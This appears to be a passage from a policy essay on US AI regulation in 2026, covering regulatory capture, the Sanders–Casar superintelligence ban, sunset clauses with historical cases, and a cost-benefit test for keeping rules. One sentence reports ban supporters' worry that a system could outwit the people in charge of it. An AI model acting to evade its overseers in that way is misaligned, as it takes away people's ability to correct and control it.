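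A compliance industry could matter more in the long run. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so auditing firms will soon earn money from the law and have a reason to defend it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals, similarly made public companies pay auditors to check their financial controls. Companies have complained about the cost ever since. Congress permanently exempted the smallest ones in 2010, but larger companies must still comply. Auditors' interests may not explain why the requirement has lasted, since investors also value the checks. Nobody has yet shown that AI auditors are numerous or rich enough to have much influence.

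Large firms can also come to favor a rule that smaller rivals find hard to meet. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than big ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

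The American AI laws are designed to avoid this by applying most of their duties only to developers with large revenues. The FRONTIER Act would also vary its requirements by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This design is fairer and protects small firms, but it probably also makes the laws easier to repeal, because the companies with the most lobbyists bear nearly all of the cost and gain little over their rivals.

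### The dispute over regulatory capture

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several AI companies asked the government to regulate them, and many politicians suspected a trick. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) describes their warnings "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Dario Amodei's November plan, which would apply to every frontier company, met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

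Trump's adviser David Sacks, who has called the plan "regulatory capture", has also argued that a company worried about the speed of its own work can slow down. Bolt (2026) reports this argument approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. In an interview in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that developers are responsible for safety and that the public alarm is "becoming a panic".

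The suspicion also exists on the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) thinks that Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

Sacks's argument about slowing down is partly right, since OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August without being ordered to. But it overlooks competition between companies. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, though both would prefer 3. A law that fines a lab more than 1 point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule and still refuse to follow it alone.

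In the same example, the plan could fail if there were a third lab in another country, outside the law. That lab would keep racing and could overtake both of the others. The scores also rest on the assumption that slowing down makes everyone safer, which Sacks disputes.

A rule can benefit both its sponsor and the public, so the sponsor's motive is a poor guide to the rule's value. The rule's details are better evidence. Capture is more likely if the law lets companies choose their evaluators, sets standards that only the sponsor's products already meet, or overrides stricter state laws. Amodei's waiting period would burden the leading company most, which is some evidence against capture, but it would also protect that company's lead by making it harder for a rival to catch up quickly using its own strongest model.

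### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than the company leaders. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI*, 2026).

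Supporters of a ban argue that once a system can outwit the people in charge of it, regulators may not get a second chance, so the ban has to be in place before the danger appears. Critics say its definitions are too broad. The free-market magazine Reason titled its 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress.

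The full ban, if Congress passed it, would probably be the hardest AI rule to repeal. It would create a department with staff and a budget, and nobody could show that the ban had prevented anything. Anyone who proposed repeal would be blamed for any harm AI did next. But the ban would also face richer opponents than any earlier safety law, because it would stop the AI companies' main business. Its definitions are the weak point whichever side wins. If they are written into the statute and turn out to cover ordinary software, officials will either ignore the law or enforce it absurdly until Congress amends it.

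### How expiry dates have worked

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it, as is normally the case. The question of renewal has to come up by that date, though the clause does not require anyone to look at the evidence.

Legislators renew security laws when voting against them feels dangerous. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them for a few weeks at a time and then, in March 2006, made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date for the other two, one of which let investigators demand business records, and renewed both six more times by the end of 2019.

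But one of those renewals changed the law substantially. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the power over business records to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An independent federal board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. When the power next came up for renewal, in June 2015, it lapsed for a day, and Congress then renewed it without the bulk collection. Congress could have ignored the board's findings if the power had had no expiry date. But the expiry date alone would probably not have changed the law, since Congress had renewed the power unchanged before. The remaining powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a new version.

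States have tried sunset laws on whole agencies. Colorado passed the first general one in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas has kept its system since 1977. The staff of a commission made up mostly of legislators review each agency about every twelve years and publish recommendations, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Texas has closed around 40 agencies and merged about 50 others, while most have continued with changes.

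Expiry also gives leverage to people who don't care about the law itself. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was close to expiring. The lieutenant governor held up a bill to renew it so that he could force a special session on other subjects, including which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature later renewed the board.

### The risk of losing a useful rule

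Critics of sunset clauses say the clauses give opponents an easy chance to end a good law. Their best example is the federal ban on assault weapons. Congress passed it in 1994 for ten years and ordered a study of its effects. The final evaluation, in 2004, concluded that renewing the ban would have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure. Criminals had used these weapons in only a small share of gun crimes, and the ban exempted weapons people already owned. About two-thirds of Americans wanted to renew the ban, but the gun owners' groups that opposed it were better organised, and Congress let it expire without a vote in the House.

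A rule can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks. Both parties broadly supported the law, but it expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding, and Congress revived it in November. The AI draft of June 2026 included an extension to 2035. Legislators often put renewals into larger bills, so they seldom consider the expiring law by itself.

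These cases suggest that an expiry date helps whichever side is better organised or more frightening to oppose. If registries had come with one, legislators would almost certainly have renewed them, because nobody wants to be blamed for letting Megan's Law lapse. A sunset clause would therefore have done little to end the laws that most needed one. It could make AI rules too easy to end, since companies would only have to block a renewal bill in one chamber or wait for a shutdown.

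That does not rule out expiry dates for AI, but it matters what happens when legislators do nothing. The table compares four designs.

| Design | If the legislature does nothing | Main weakness for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sunset clause | The rule ends | Companies need only block a renewal |
| Mandatory review | The rule continues | Legislators can ignore the review |
| Thresholds that an agency can update | The rule continues, with new thresholds | Companies or other groups can press the agency to loosen or widen it |
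| Expiry tied to a published evaluation | The result decides | Both sides will fight over who evaluates and how |

SB 53 relies on mandatory review, but only the legislature can act on the recommendations. Michigan's legislature ignored a court's deadline for amending its registry law, so an advisory report is unlikely to put much pressure on legislators.

Updating thresholds solves the narrower problem that a fixed one, like SB 53's 10²⁶ computing operations, goes out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation. Ball objected to a similar power in SB 1047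 because the agency could have lowered one of the thresholds until it covered almost any model in a field such as education. A legislature could address both concerns by letting the agency change the threshold only within fixed limits and with published reasons.

The last design suits AI reporting duties best, since an evaluator can test them by planting fake incidents in developers' logs. If the duty meets a standard fixed in the statute, it continues for another five years without a vote. If it fails, it ends after a year unless the legislature votes to keep or repair it. If companies withhold the data, the duty continues, because otherwise they could end it by refusing to cooperate. Legislators would have to fund the evaluation when they pass the law, so that neither side can later stop it by cutting its budget.

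This shifts the fight to who does the evaluation and what counts as failure, and companies will have strong views on both. But they would have to win that argument in public before anyone knows the results. The danger with chatbot laws is automatic renewal, so an expiry date after the trial is published would make more sense for them, because legislators would have to vote with the evidence in front of them.

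### Which mistake costs more

Legislators who decide whether to keep an uncertain rule can make two mistakes. They can keep one that does nothing, or drop one that was working. Keeping the rule is worth it if

$$q \times r \times D > K$$

where $q$ is the chance that the rule works, $r$ is how much a working rule cuts the yearly chance of a disaster, $D$ is the damage from the disaster and $K$ is what the rule costs each year.

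Suppose a rule that works would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and the disaster would cost $100 billion. A working rule is then worth $500 million a year. If a reporting requirement costs the industry $20 million a year, legislators should keep it if there is at least a 4% chance that it works. A mandatory delay that costs $5 billion a year would not be worth it even if it certainly worked. If the disaster would cost $2 trillion, a working rule is worth $10 billion a year, and the delay would be justified if it had at least a 50% chance of working.

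Nobody knows these figures, and the results depend heavily on them. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.01%, a rule that halves it is worth $5 million a year, and even the reporting duty costs too much. The formula does explain why a cheap rule needs far less evidence than an expensive one, but it leaves out whether a mistake can be fixed. A useless reporting duty would cost $600 million over thirty years, but a legislature can end that expense at any time, while it cannot reverse a disaster.

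*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) makes a political version of this argument. Salib, a law professor sceptical of most AI regulation, defended SB 1047 and the RAISE Act against critics who wanted a better-drafted federal law. He thought their objections, such as that terms were vague and enforcement was underfunded, would apply to almost any law, and that the likely alternative was no law at all. In June 2025 he predicted that Congress would not act on AI safety soon, and eighteen months later it still had not.

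The registries show the risk of applying this reasoning too freely. Legislators also thought of them as cheap, and for the state they were, at about $430 per person. They would easily have passed the formula's test, because $K$ left out the harm to registrants' jobs, homes and families. The costs of a reporting duty fall mostly on large companies and are easy to count. But if a rule required identity checks on everyone who uses a capable model, or barred teenagers from using one, much of the burden would fall on people who are as poorly organised as registrants, and legislators should count it before they vote.
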